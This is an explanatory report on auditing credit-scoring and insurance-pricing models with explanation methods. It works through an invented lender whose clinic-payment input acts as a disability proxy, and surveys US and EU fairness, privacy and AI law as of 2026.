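# Using explanation methods to check credit and insurance models for compliance with fairness and privacy law

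## What an explanation audit checks

Lenders and insurers use statistical models to decide who gets a loan or a policy, and at what price. Many countries have laws that limit how these decisions may treat people of different race, sex or disability, and what firms may do with personal information. Checking whether a model complies is hard when it is a neural network or a collection of hundreds of decision trees, because people can't work out its decision rule by reading it. Post-hoc explanations can help. They describe how a finished model produces its outputs, and are computed from outside without changing the model. For example, an explanation might rank the inputs by influence, or identify a small change to an applicant's file that would have turned a refusal into an approval.

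An explanation audit applies such tools to a model already in use. The auditor has three questions:

- Which inputs dominate the model's outputs?
- Does the model treat some groups worse than others, and through which inputs?
- What private facts about people escape through the decisions, the scores or the explanations?

The groups are people who share a protected attribute, such as race, sex or disability. The law forbids or limits treating people differently based on these attributes.

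### What the models take in and put out

A credit model starts from an applicant's file, which usually covers occupation, income, account balance, card use and bill payments, and sometimes age, marital status and education (Valdrighi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024, *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring*). The model uses this information to estimate the probability that the applicant will default within a set period. The lender compares that probability with a cut-off, often also considering factors such as how much it could lose, and approves or refuses the application. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability, remains the benchmark method. Gradient boosting, a popular machine-learning alternative, builds a long sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

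Some of the inputs are themselves scores, such as the FICO score, the best-known in the United States. *Understanding credit scores*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, lists its components as payment history (35%), total debt (30%), length of credit history (15%), new credit (10%) and types of credit (10%).

Lenders are now also using bank-account records. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, tested how much these records improve predictions of default, using US accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. A logistic regression on credit-bureau data reached 0.865. Switching to machine learning added 0.018, while adding bank-account data to the logistic regression added only 0.003. The sample included few people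 with thin credit files, for whom Zhao and Cochran expect larger gains. For most applicants in the study, the predictive benefit was small, yet a bank statement reveals much more about a person's life than a credit file does. The CFPB's *Executive Summary of the FCRA Medical Information Rule* (2025) acknowledges that it would be "practically difficult to remove medical expenses from account transaction histories".

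An insurance pricing model outputs a price rather than a yes or no. The insurer predicts a policyholder's claims from permitted characteristics and bases the premium on that prediction. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes the result as a fixed function from rating variables to a price, so the same profile always gets the same quote. Some car insurers also use credit data, offering better rates to customers with good credit, according to *Credit Scores*, by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee.

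### An invented lender

Real models have dozens or thousands of inputs. The following lender is invented, and small enough to work out by hand. It scores each applicant as

$$\text{Score} = 0.50 + 0.20\,I + 0.15\,H - 0.25\,Z$$

and approves anyone who scores 0.60 or more. Each input is 0 or 1. *I* is 1 if the applicant's income is above a certain line, *H* is 1 if the payment record is clean, and *Z* is 1 if the bank statement shows regular payments to a clinic or pharmacy. The score is a points total, with higher being better, and not a probability.

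Of the applicants, 80% have no disability (group A) and 20% have one (group B). The rates of *I*, *H* and *Z* are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1 in group A, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5 in group B. The three inputs are independent within each group, so the share of each group with any given profile is a product of three numbers. Disability is not an input, and the lender does not record it.

| I | H | Z | Score | Decision | Share of group A | Share of group B |
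|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | refuse | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | approve | 16.2% | 7.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 | approve | 25.2% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | approve | 37.8% | 17.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | refuse | 1.2% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | refuse | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | refuse | 2.8% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | approve | 4.2% | 17.5% |

The rule behind the table is simple. An applicant without clinic payments needs either a good income or a clean record. An applicant with clinic payments needs both. Adding up the approved rows gives each group's approval rate:

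$$\text{A: } 0.9 \times (1 - 0.4 \times 0.3) + 0.1 \times (0.6 \times 0.7) = 0.792 + 0.042 = 83.4\%$$

$$\text{B: } 0.5 \times (1 - 0.5 \times 0.3) + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 0.7) = 0.425 + 0.175 = 60.0\%$$

Dividing 60.0 by 83.4 gives 0.72. If equal numbers of people with and without a disability applied, those with a disability would get 72 approvals for every 100 that the others got.

### Why removing the protected attribute does not remove bias

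The invented lender's formula does not use disability as an input, but the gap exists anyway. Computer scientists call leaving out the protected attribute "fairness through unawareness". Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismiss it as ineffective because of "redundant encodings", meaning that other inputs carry the information the lender removed. Such an input is a proxy, a permitted input that stands in for a protected attribute because the two are statistically associated. Several inputs together can also act as a proxy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a résumé, which can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history, which reveals it only as a whole.

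How strong a proxy is *Z*? Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that suits the case. (Sharma works at Upstart, an online lending company.) Take the value of the input that points most strongly to the group, and ask how much more common it is inside the group than outside. That ratio is the Bayes factor, and it converts the odds of membership before seeing the input into the odds after:

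$$\frac{P(B \mid Z=1)}{P(A \mid Z=1)} = \frac{0.5}{0.1} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 5 \times 0.25 = 1.25$$

Seeing clinic payments on the bank statement raises the probability that an applicant has a disability from 20% to 56%, or odds of 1.25 to 1. A low income has a Bayes factor of only 1.25, and the payment record has a Bayes factor of 1, which means it gives no information about disability.

Sharma sets the threshold on the Bayes factor rather than the final probability because a probability threshold can miss inputs that are strong evidence of membership in a small group. A rule that flags an input only when it makes membership 95% certain requires a factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, and about 614 for a group that makes up 3%. For the invented lender's group B it would require 76, so *Z*, with a factor of 5, would pass easily. The mathematics doesn't determine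 where to set the threshold. Sharma leaves that to the firm, suggesting as reference points the factors of inputs, such as credit scores, that reviewers already accept despite group differences. So a factor of 5 establishes that *Z* carries information about disability, but not whether the lender may use it, which is partly a legal question.

The same thing happens inside a model when a firm fits it to past data. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, show how with one formula. Let $\mu(x,d)$ be the expected claims of a customer with permitted characteristics $x$ and protected characteristic $d$. An insurer that leaves $d$ out ends up charging

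$$\mu(x) = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d \mid x)$$

This is an average over the groups, weighted by how likely the customer is to belong to each, given everything else in the file. The insurer never computes those weights, but fitting the model builds them into the price. If *Z* were the only input, the price for customers with clinic payments would put 56% weight on the claims of people with a disability, and the price for customers without them would put 12%. The effect disappears if the protected characteristic doesn't help predict claims once $x$ is known, because the averaged terms are then equal.

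Besides relying on proxies, a blind model can misjudge risk because it has too little information. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, obtained data on 79,251 personal loans from a US fintech platform whose model excluded race and gender. The platform withheld its risk score, so they trained their own blind model on the same inputs. It underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Profits fitted this pattern, with Black borrowers paying too little for their actual risk and women too much. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to women returned 9.1%, against 8.3% for men.

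Adding race and gender to the model corrected the errors, but doing so would break US lending law. Overall accuracy barely changed (the AUC went from 0.665 to 0.667), so a lender tracking only accuracy would have missed the problem. Coots and colleagues had to infer race and gender from names and addresses, which makes the size of the gaps less certain. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume which group a model harms when it leaves out race and gender.

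### Three measures of worse treatment

Auditors need a definition of "treated worse" before they can test for it, and the possible definitions conflict. Here, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the lender approves the applicant, $Y=1$ means the applicant repays or would have repaid, $S$ is the score and $G$ is the group.

**Approval-rate ratio.** This is the approval rate of the less approved group divided by that of the more approved group:

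$$\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A)}$$

US lenders call it the adverse impact ratio. A common warning line is 0.8, so the invented lender's 0.72 would draw attention, but 0.8 is not a universal standard. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who work in or around US lending compliance for *The Fair Lending Model* and found that firms differ in both their measures and their thresholds. One interviewee complained of "no concrete, crispy, guidance" from regulators. The ratio is easy to compute because it needs only decisions and group membership, but it ignores creditworthiness. As Hardt and colleagues point out, a lender could equalise approval rates by picking good risks in one group and approving people at random in the other.

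**Equal true-positive rates.** Hardt and colleagues propose looking only at people who would repay, and requiring that they have the same chance of approval in each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

True-positive rates are hard to measure because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Suppose that 90% of the invented lender's approved applicants repay, in both groups. If half of the refused applicants would also have repaid, the true-positive rates are 90% for group A and 73% for group B. If only a tenth would have repaid, the rates are 98% and 93%. The gap is 17 points in the first case and 5 in the second, and the lender cannot tell from its own records which assumption is closer to the truth.

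**Calibration within groups.** Here the requirement is that a given score means the same thing whoever holds it:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=B) \quad \text{for every } s$$

If the score is a probability of repayment, both sides should also equal $s$. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures miscalibration as the difference between the two sides at each score, so an auditor can report how large it is and at which scores it occurs. The fintech model failed on this measure.

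A lender would like to pass all of these, and usually cannot. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a calibrated score cannot also give repayers the same average score in both groups and defaulters the same average score in both groups, unless the groups repay at equal rates or prediction is perfect. The argument is short. Let $p$ be a group's repayment rate, $x$ the average score of its repayers and $y$ the average score of its defaulters. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to $p$, so

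$$p = p\,x + (1-p)\,y, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{y}{1-x}$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same for both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so $p$ must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where $x=1$ and $y=0$. The proof uses both averages, so the theorem restricts a lender that cares only about repayers, as in equal true-positive rates, less than it may seem to. Equal approval rates also conflict with the other criteria. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a result that any two of equal approval rates, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible.

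Failing a fairness measure also does not prove that anything improper happened. Lindholm and colleagues construct an insurance example in which the price equals the expected claim, and the protected characteristic adds no information about claims once the permitted characteristics are known. That price still fails the insurance versions of equal approval rates, equal error rates and calibration. An auditor therefore has to choose a measure that fits the legal question, and do so before seeing the results, because someone who wants the model to pass can usually find one of the three measures that it passes.

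### Dominant inputs and escaping facts

A dominant variable is an input that accounts for a large share of a model's outputs or decisions. Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, found one in a gradient-boosting model that they trained on a public credit-card dataset. The customer's most recent repayment status outweighed every other input so heavily that the model often failed to predict default by people who had just paid on time, and often failed to predict payment by people who had just been late. Dominance was a sign of poor modelling in that case, but it can also be harmless. Whether a variable is dominant also depends on what one measures. *Z* has the largest weight in the invented lender's formula, but 82% of applicants have no clinic payments, and *Z* makes no difference to the decision for anyone with both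 a good income and a clean record, or with neither.

Dominance also gives no information about groups until the auditor adds group data. An explanation of this lender's model can identify *I*, *H* and *Z* but not disability, because disability is not one of the model's inputs. Gideon and John (2026) point out in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that common explanation methods follow the correlations a model has learned, not the causes behind them. They warn that a system can pass every explanation-based fairness test and remain deeply unfair.

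Privacy leakage is the disclosure of private facts through a model's decisions, scores or explanations. In *Beyond Verification*, Sonna, Grastien and Benn (2025) define it precisely for decisions. They divide the inputs into open ones, which an observer can see, and private ones. A decision is safe if some other possible applicant has the same open inputs and the same outcome but a different value of the sensitive fact. Suppose a landlord knows the invented lender's rule, knows that a tenant has a good income and a late payment on record, and hears that the lender refused the tenant a loan. The landlord can conclude with certainty that the tenant makes regular payments to a clinic or pharmacy, because without them the tenant would have scored 0.70 and got the loan.

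Sonna and colleagues assume that inputs are independent of each other, which rules out proxies, so their definition covers the clinic payments but not the disability the landlord can guess at from them. Explanations can also expose people to membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) report in *SoK* that this exposure can be greater for members of minority groups.

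## What the law asks of credit and insurance models

The hypothetical lender approves applicants with a disability at 0.72 times the rate of other applicants. That may be unlawful, depending on the kind of loan, the state, and why the lender scores clinic payments, so an auditor needs to know which law applies before measuring anything. The main US statute on credit discrimination, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), does not list disability as a protected characteristic. The Fair Housing Act does, so a mortgage lender using the same model would have a legal problem that a credit-card issuer might not.

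### What US lenders may score

ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised rights under federal consumer credit law. Everyone agrees that the statute covers disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of one of these attributes. The simplest case is a model that takes a protected attribute as an input. Age is a partial exception, because a statistically sound scoring system may use age as long as it does not count old age against an applicant.

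Proxies are harder to audit. Under commentary that the CFPB adopted in April 2026, a neutral criterion is unlawful if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected attribute. The auditor therefore has to establish both that the input carries information about the group and that somebody chose it for that reason. Suppose two lenders use identical formulas that deduct points for regular money transfers abroad, which track national origin. One lender does this because it found in its data that these customers default more often, and the other because it wants fewer immigrant customers. Any explanation method would give the same results for both formulas, but only the second lender's rule is a proxy under the commentary. To distinguish them, the auditor needs emails, design documents and records of the inputs each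 lender considered and dropped.

Statistics may still help to prove intent, though nobody knows how much. Industry groups asked the CFPB to declare that a statistical imbalance alone never establishes disparate treatment. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which announced the new rule, the CFPB declined and left the question to the courts. It also declined to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' demographics to check their own compliance, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

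The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) bars lenders from using medical information to decide who is eligible for credit. An exception covers financial facts such as debts and expenses, but a lender relying on it must treat the medical item no worse than a comparable non-medical one and must not take the applicant's health into account. The CFPB narrowed the exception in January 2025, and a federal court in Texas vacated that change six months later. The invented lender deducts 0.25 for regular payments to a clinic and nothing for regular payments to a gym, so it probably breaks this rule even if its approval rates are equal across groups. An auditor can check by changing the payee on a test file and seeing whether the score changes.

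### Reasons for a refusal

A lender that refuses an application generally has 30 days to send an adverse action notice. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, requires the notice to state the specific principal reasons or to tell the applicant how to get them. Telling someone that they missed the minimum score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender really scored, that the lender may not leave out a principal reason, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The 2026 rule left all of this alone, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms. (NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule.)

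The commentary allows lenders to use various methods to identify the principal reasons, and it describes two. Both compare the points an applicant earned on each input with the average points earned by a comparison group, and report the inputs with the largest shortfalls. The comparison group is all applicants in one method and applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off in the other.

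The choice can change the answer. Take the applicant whom the invented lender refuses at 0.45, with a good income, a late payment on record and regular clinic payments:

| Comparison group | Shortfall on payment record | Shortfall on clinic payments |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.105 | 0.205 |
| Applicants who scored exactly 0.60 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Applicants who scored 0.60 or 0.65 | 0.150 | 0.194 |

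Everyone who scores exactly 0.60 also has clinic payments, so a lender that compares the applicant with that group would report only the late payment. But the applicant would have got the loan with either a clean record or no clinic payments. The notice would therefore follow one of the described methods yet arguably omit a principal reason. An auditor should record the lender's method and comparison group before judging any notice. Checking whether the stated reasons match what the model did requires testing.

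The FCRA also requires lenders and insurers to tell a consumer when a credit report contributed to a refusal or to worse terms. If a credit score played a part, they must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it.

### The dispute over disparate impact

For almost 50 years Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". A practice that harmed a protected group more than others could violate ECOA even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet with less disparity. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July 2026, that deletes the test and states that ECOA does not provide for it.

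The CFPB argues mainly from the statute's wording. The US Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and in housing law in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). In the housing case, the court relied on the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which refers to the consequences of an action rather than the actor's state of mind. Employment law has a similar phrase, "otherwise adversely affect". ECOA only forbids a lender to "discriminate" against applicants "on the basis of" the listed attributes.

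*Inclusive Communities* also accepted disparate-impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act, on mortgage lending, which complicates the CFPB's argument because that section, like ECOA, doesn't mention consequences. The CFPB replies that the section sits beside an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. It reads ECOA's exemptions as all excusing conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status, and concludes that nothing in ECOA indicates that Congress had effects in mind.

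Opponents read the same words differently. NCLC points out that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" when describing disparate impact, and that a 1976 Senate report said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices and should use *Griggs* as a guide. Commenters opposing the proposal added that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. They also noted that punitive damages under ECOA depend partly on the extent to which a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are not. The CFPB answers that there are degrees of intent and that committee reports are not law.

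The courts of appeals have not settled whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two have accepted such claims and two have assumed without deciding that they exist. None has rejected them, but the two that accepted them gave little analysis of the statute's text, and the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds.

The CFPB also worries that lenders who fear liability will adjust their policies by race to even out results, which could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Commenters replied that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders doing so. They also argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. This seems right, because a model can combine hundreds of inputs into a proxy that nobody designed. Under the new rule, such a proxy is lawful however large a gap it creates between groups.

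The opponents have the stronger historical argument, but the CFPB has the kind of textual argument that the present Supreme Court tends to favour. The rule will not settle the dispute, because since *Loper Bright* (2024) courts decide for themselves what a statute means and do not defer to the agency's reading.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments are scheduled through 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback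 of Fair Lending Protections*. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side in the Washington case to appeal and the question to reach the Supreme Court.

A lender that refuses credit today faces a modest risk of a disparate-impact claim under ECOA if a court later strikes the rule down. ECOA allows five years to sue, but it also protects a lender that acts in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. The risk under other laws is larger.

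### Where disparate impact survives

The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans, and it protects people with disabilities. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which administers the act, proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulations and leave the standards to the courts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). Repeal would remove HUD's version of the test but not the right to bring disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the statute itself allows them.

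*Inclusive Communities* also limited the claims by requiring the plaintiff to identify a policy and show that it caused the gap in outcomes. If the plaintiff succeeds, the lender can defend the policy as serving a valid interest. The question is then whether another policy, called a less discriminatory alternative, would serve that interest with less harm. If the invented lender made mortgages, the 0.72 ratio would be evidence of the gap, and the scoring of clinic payments would be the policy. An auditor could estimate how much that policy contributed to the gap by recomputing the approval rates without it.

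Federal agencies are unlikely to bring disparate-impact cases at present. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which shares responsibility for enforcing credit law, ended its disparate-impact enforcement in August 2026. Private plaintiffs can still sue under the Fair Housing Act, and some states have opposed the federal change. A coalition of 21 attorneys general objected to the CFPB's proposed amendments to Regulation B, according to *Attorneys general pen letter against CFPB's amendments to Regulation B* (Orrick, 2025).

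State law matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, which the Fair Housing Act generally does not cover. NCLC says California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may violate the state's fair-lending law, which does cover disability. The invented lender's 0.72 could therefore be relevant under New York law even for a small personal loan.

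New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the lenders' trade association has asked a federal court to strike the rule down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices. The association is applying the CFPB's constitutional argument to a state rule, so a win could threaten similar rules in other states.

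California's legislature has passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement of antidiscrimination law in lending and housing, according to *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026), dated 3 September 2026. Before relying on the bill, a lender would need to check the state's official bill record for the governor's decision and the effective date.

### Guidance on bank models

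Bank examiners also ask how well a bank understands and controls its models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management, a bank's process for validating, documenting and monitoring its models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, covers statistical models and non-generative, non-agentic AI models, including nearly all credit scoring models. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

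SR 26-2 gives explanation methods a limited role. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, it suggests "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models as a more practical way to check whether the design is sound. It also covers models that banks buy from vendors, who may withhold the code and data. It recommends that independent experts challenge each important model.

The document defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, so unfair treatment of applicants counts only if it costs the bank money. A credit model could therefore pass a thorough validation under this definition and still discriminate. A clean validation report is evidence about accuracy and controls, but it provides little evidence about fair lending unless the bank added its own fairness tests.

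The OCC followed on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the agency's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, but the OCC calls it "more applicable" to generative and agentic systems and refers examiners to the April guidance for other models. A gradient-boosting credit model falls mainly under SR 26-2, while an AI agent that collects applicants' documents and recommends decisions falls mainly under the November framework. That framework ties the strength of controls to the harm a failure could do, not to how sophisticated the technology is.

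Neither document is a binding rule. The agencies state in SR 26-2 that it sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. The OCC's framework guides examiners' judgement, and the agency expects to revise the framework regularly. An auditor would therefore be wrong to report that a bank "violated SR 26-2".

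### European data protection law

EU law gives people more rights to information about a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both lenders and insurers. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but a firm relying on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

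In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A person whom a bank had refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, and SCHUFA disclosed only the outlines. Until the ruling, credit agencies could argue that Article 22 did not apply to them because they only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. The court found that this reading would leave a gap in protection, since the bank doesn't know how the agency computes the score and the agency would owe the applicant no explanation.

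An auditor can measure whether a bank "draws strongly" on a score from the bank's records, which show how often staff approve applicants with poor scores, how often they refuse applicants with good ones, and what else they look at. If the decision follows the score in 99 cases out of 100, a human signature on the form probably changes little. An explanation of the scoring model gives no information about how much staff rely on the score, because that happens outside the model.

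In February 2025, the court ruled in case C-203/22 on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computing step would meet this requirement. The court suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

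That is close to a counterfactual explanation. For the refused applicant with a score of 0.45, the invented lender could write that a clean payment record, or the absence of regular clinic payments, would have led to approval. The court required the principles *actually applied*, so a fluent account that misdescribes the model would not comply. It also ruled that a firm cannot refuse outright by citing trade secrets. The firm has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the applicant's interest in access against the firm's interest in secrecy.

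The GDPR also limits which inputs a firm may use. The data minimisation principle in Article 5 requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Zhao and Cochran found that bank-account records improved predictions only slightly, which would make it hard to defend collecting them for every applicant, though perhaps not for people with thin credit files. Importance rankings can help identify unnecessary inputs, because an input with almost no influence is hard to call necessary. They can't establish that a strongly influential input is necessary, since another input may predict equally well and intrude less on privacy.

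Health data has stronger protection under Article 9. In 2022, in case C-184/20, the Court of Justice held that this protection also covers data that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact, and regular payments to a clinic seem a clear example. For most consumer loans other than mortgages, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from using Article 9 data in creditworthiness assessments at all. It also gives consumers a right to an explanation and a human review when the assessment is automated. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. In the EU, so, the invented lender would have to drop *Z* before anyone computed an approval-rate ratio.

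That ratio can still matter in Europe. EU directives forbid indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, on grounds of race and sex in access to goods and services. For disability, the auditor has to check national law. The Court of Justice ruled in *Test-Achats* (2011) that insurers may not charge men and women different premiums, even where statistics show that their risks differ.

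### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists these uses, which include evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, except to detect fraud, and risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Car and home insurance are not on the list. The Act applies only to "AI systems", and under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on that term, it could be argued that some simple statistical scorecards don't qualify.

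The EU AI Act requires firms that develop high-risk systems to manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight. It allows them to process sensitive data to detect bias under strict conditions. Lenders and insurers that use these systems must assess their impact on fundamental rights before first using them.

Under Article 86, a person who is significantly affected by a decision and believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights has the right to ask the firm using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it also covers decisions that a loan officer makes after consulting a score. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

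The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The right in Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on its face it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those systems for credit and insurance do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether people can use the right before then. A cautious firm will prepare to answer requests now. Many guides still give the old date, so auditors should work from the consolidated text in the EU's official database. They should do the same for the GDPR, because the Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword parts of it, including Article 22.

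### US insurance law

In the United States, the states regulate insurance, and their central concept is the "unfairly discriminatory" rate. Unlike in antidiscrimination law, this usually means that price differences fail to reflect differences in expected losses and expenses. An insurer may, and should, charge two customers different prices when their risks differ, but doing so when their risks are equal violates the standard. State laws also prohibit the use of particular attributes, above all race, but many do not address proxies that also predict claims.

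Colorado's SB21-169, a law from 2021, does. It covers insurers' use of external consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and social media, and of algorithms built on that data. The protected attributes include race, sex, disability and sexual orientation. The law's definition of unfair discrimination has three elements, each of which an audit can examine:

- The data or algorithm correlates with a protected attribute.
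- Its use produces a disproportionately negative outcome for that group.
- The negative outcome exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice, including losses and underwriting costs.

The last element is difficult to check because it permits some disparity and forbids only the excess. The auditor therefore needs claims data as well as prices, and a way of estimating group membership. Colorado has put the law into effect in stages. Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers to have a governance and risk-management framework for external data and models. It applied to life insurers from November 2023, and the state extended it to private car and health insurers from October 2025. A 2023 draft regulation would have separately required life insurers to test their outcomes by race. An insurer can comply fully with Regulation 10-1-1 without knowing whether its model meets the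 statutory definition.

Other states rely more on guidance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half of the states have since issued a version of it. The bulletin restates that existing law applies to decisions made with AI, without adding new prohibitions, and sets out the written programme of governance, testing and vendor oversight that regulators expect from insurers. The NAIC has also developed an examination tool, which a dozen states have been piloting in 2026. It is a set of questionnaires about how widely an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, which systems are high-risk and what data they use. Examiners can use the answers to decide what to investigate, but not to establish whether a price is fair.

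New York's Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024 comes closest to audit instructions. The state's financial regulator expects insurers not to use external data or AI in underwriting or pricing unless they can establish that the result does not discriminate unfairly or unlawfully. An insurer should first test whether its use of the data has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer should ask whether there is a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the effect, and then search for a less discriminatory variable or method. The letter lists possible measures, including the approval-rate ratio. The regulator also expects insurers to give specific reasons for adverse decisions, and they cannot withhold those reasons because a vendor keeps its model secret. The letter states how the regulator interprets existing New York law and is not itself a regulation.

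### Legal questions and the evidence they need

| Legal question | Evidence needed | Can explanations supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use a protected attribute? (ECOA, state insurance law) | List of inputs, code, records of manual overrides | Partly. They show an input's influence inside the model, but not what staff do outside it. |
| Did the firm choose a proxy in order to disadvantage a group? (ECOA) | Design documents, messages, rejected alternatives, group data | No. Identical models can have different motives behind them. |
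| Does the lender treat medical payments worse than similar payments? (FCRA) | Test files that differ only in the payee | Yes. |
| Does the notice give the specific principal reasons? (Regulation B) | Notices, the model's outputs, the method for selecting reasons | Yes, if the explanation is faithful to the model. |
| Does a policy cause worse outcomes for a group? (Fair Housing Act, state law) | Decisions, group membership, approval rates with and without the policy | Partly. They suggest which input to test, but group data has to establish the gap. |
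| Is there a less discriminatory alternative? (Fair Housing Act, New York circular) | Alternative models, compared on accuracy and on group outcomes | Partly. They suggest what to change, and the firm then has to build and test it. |
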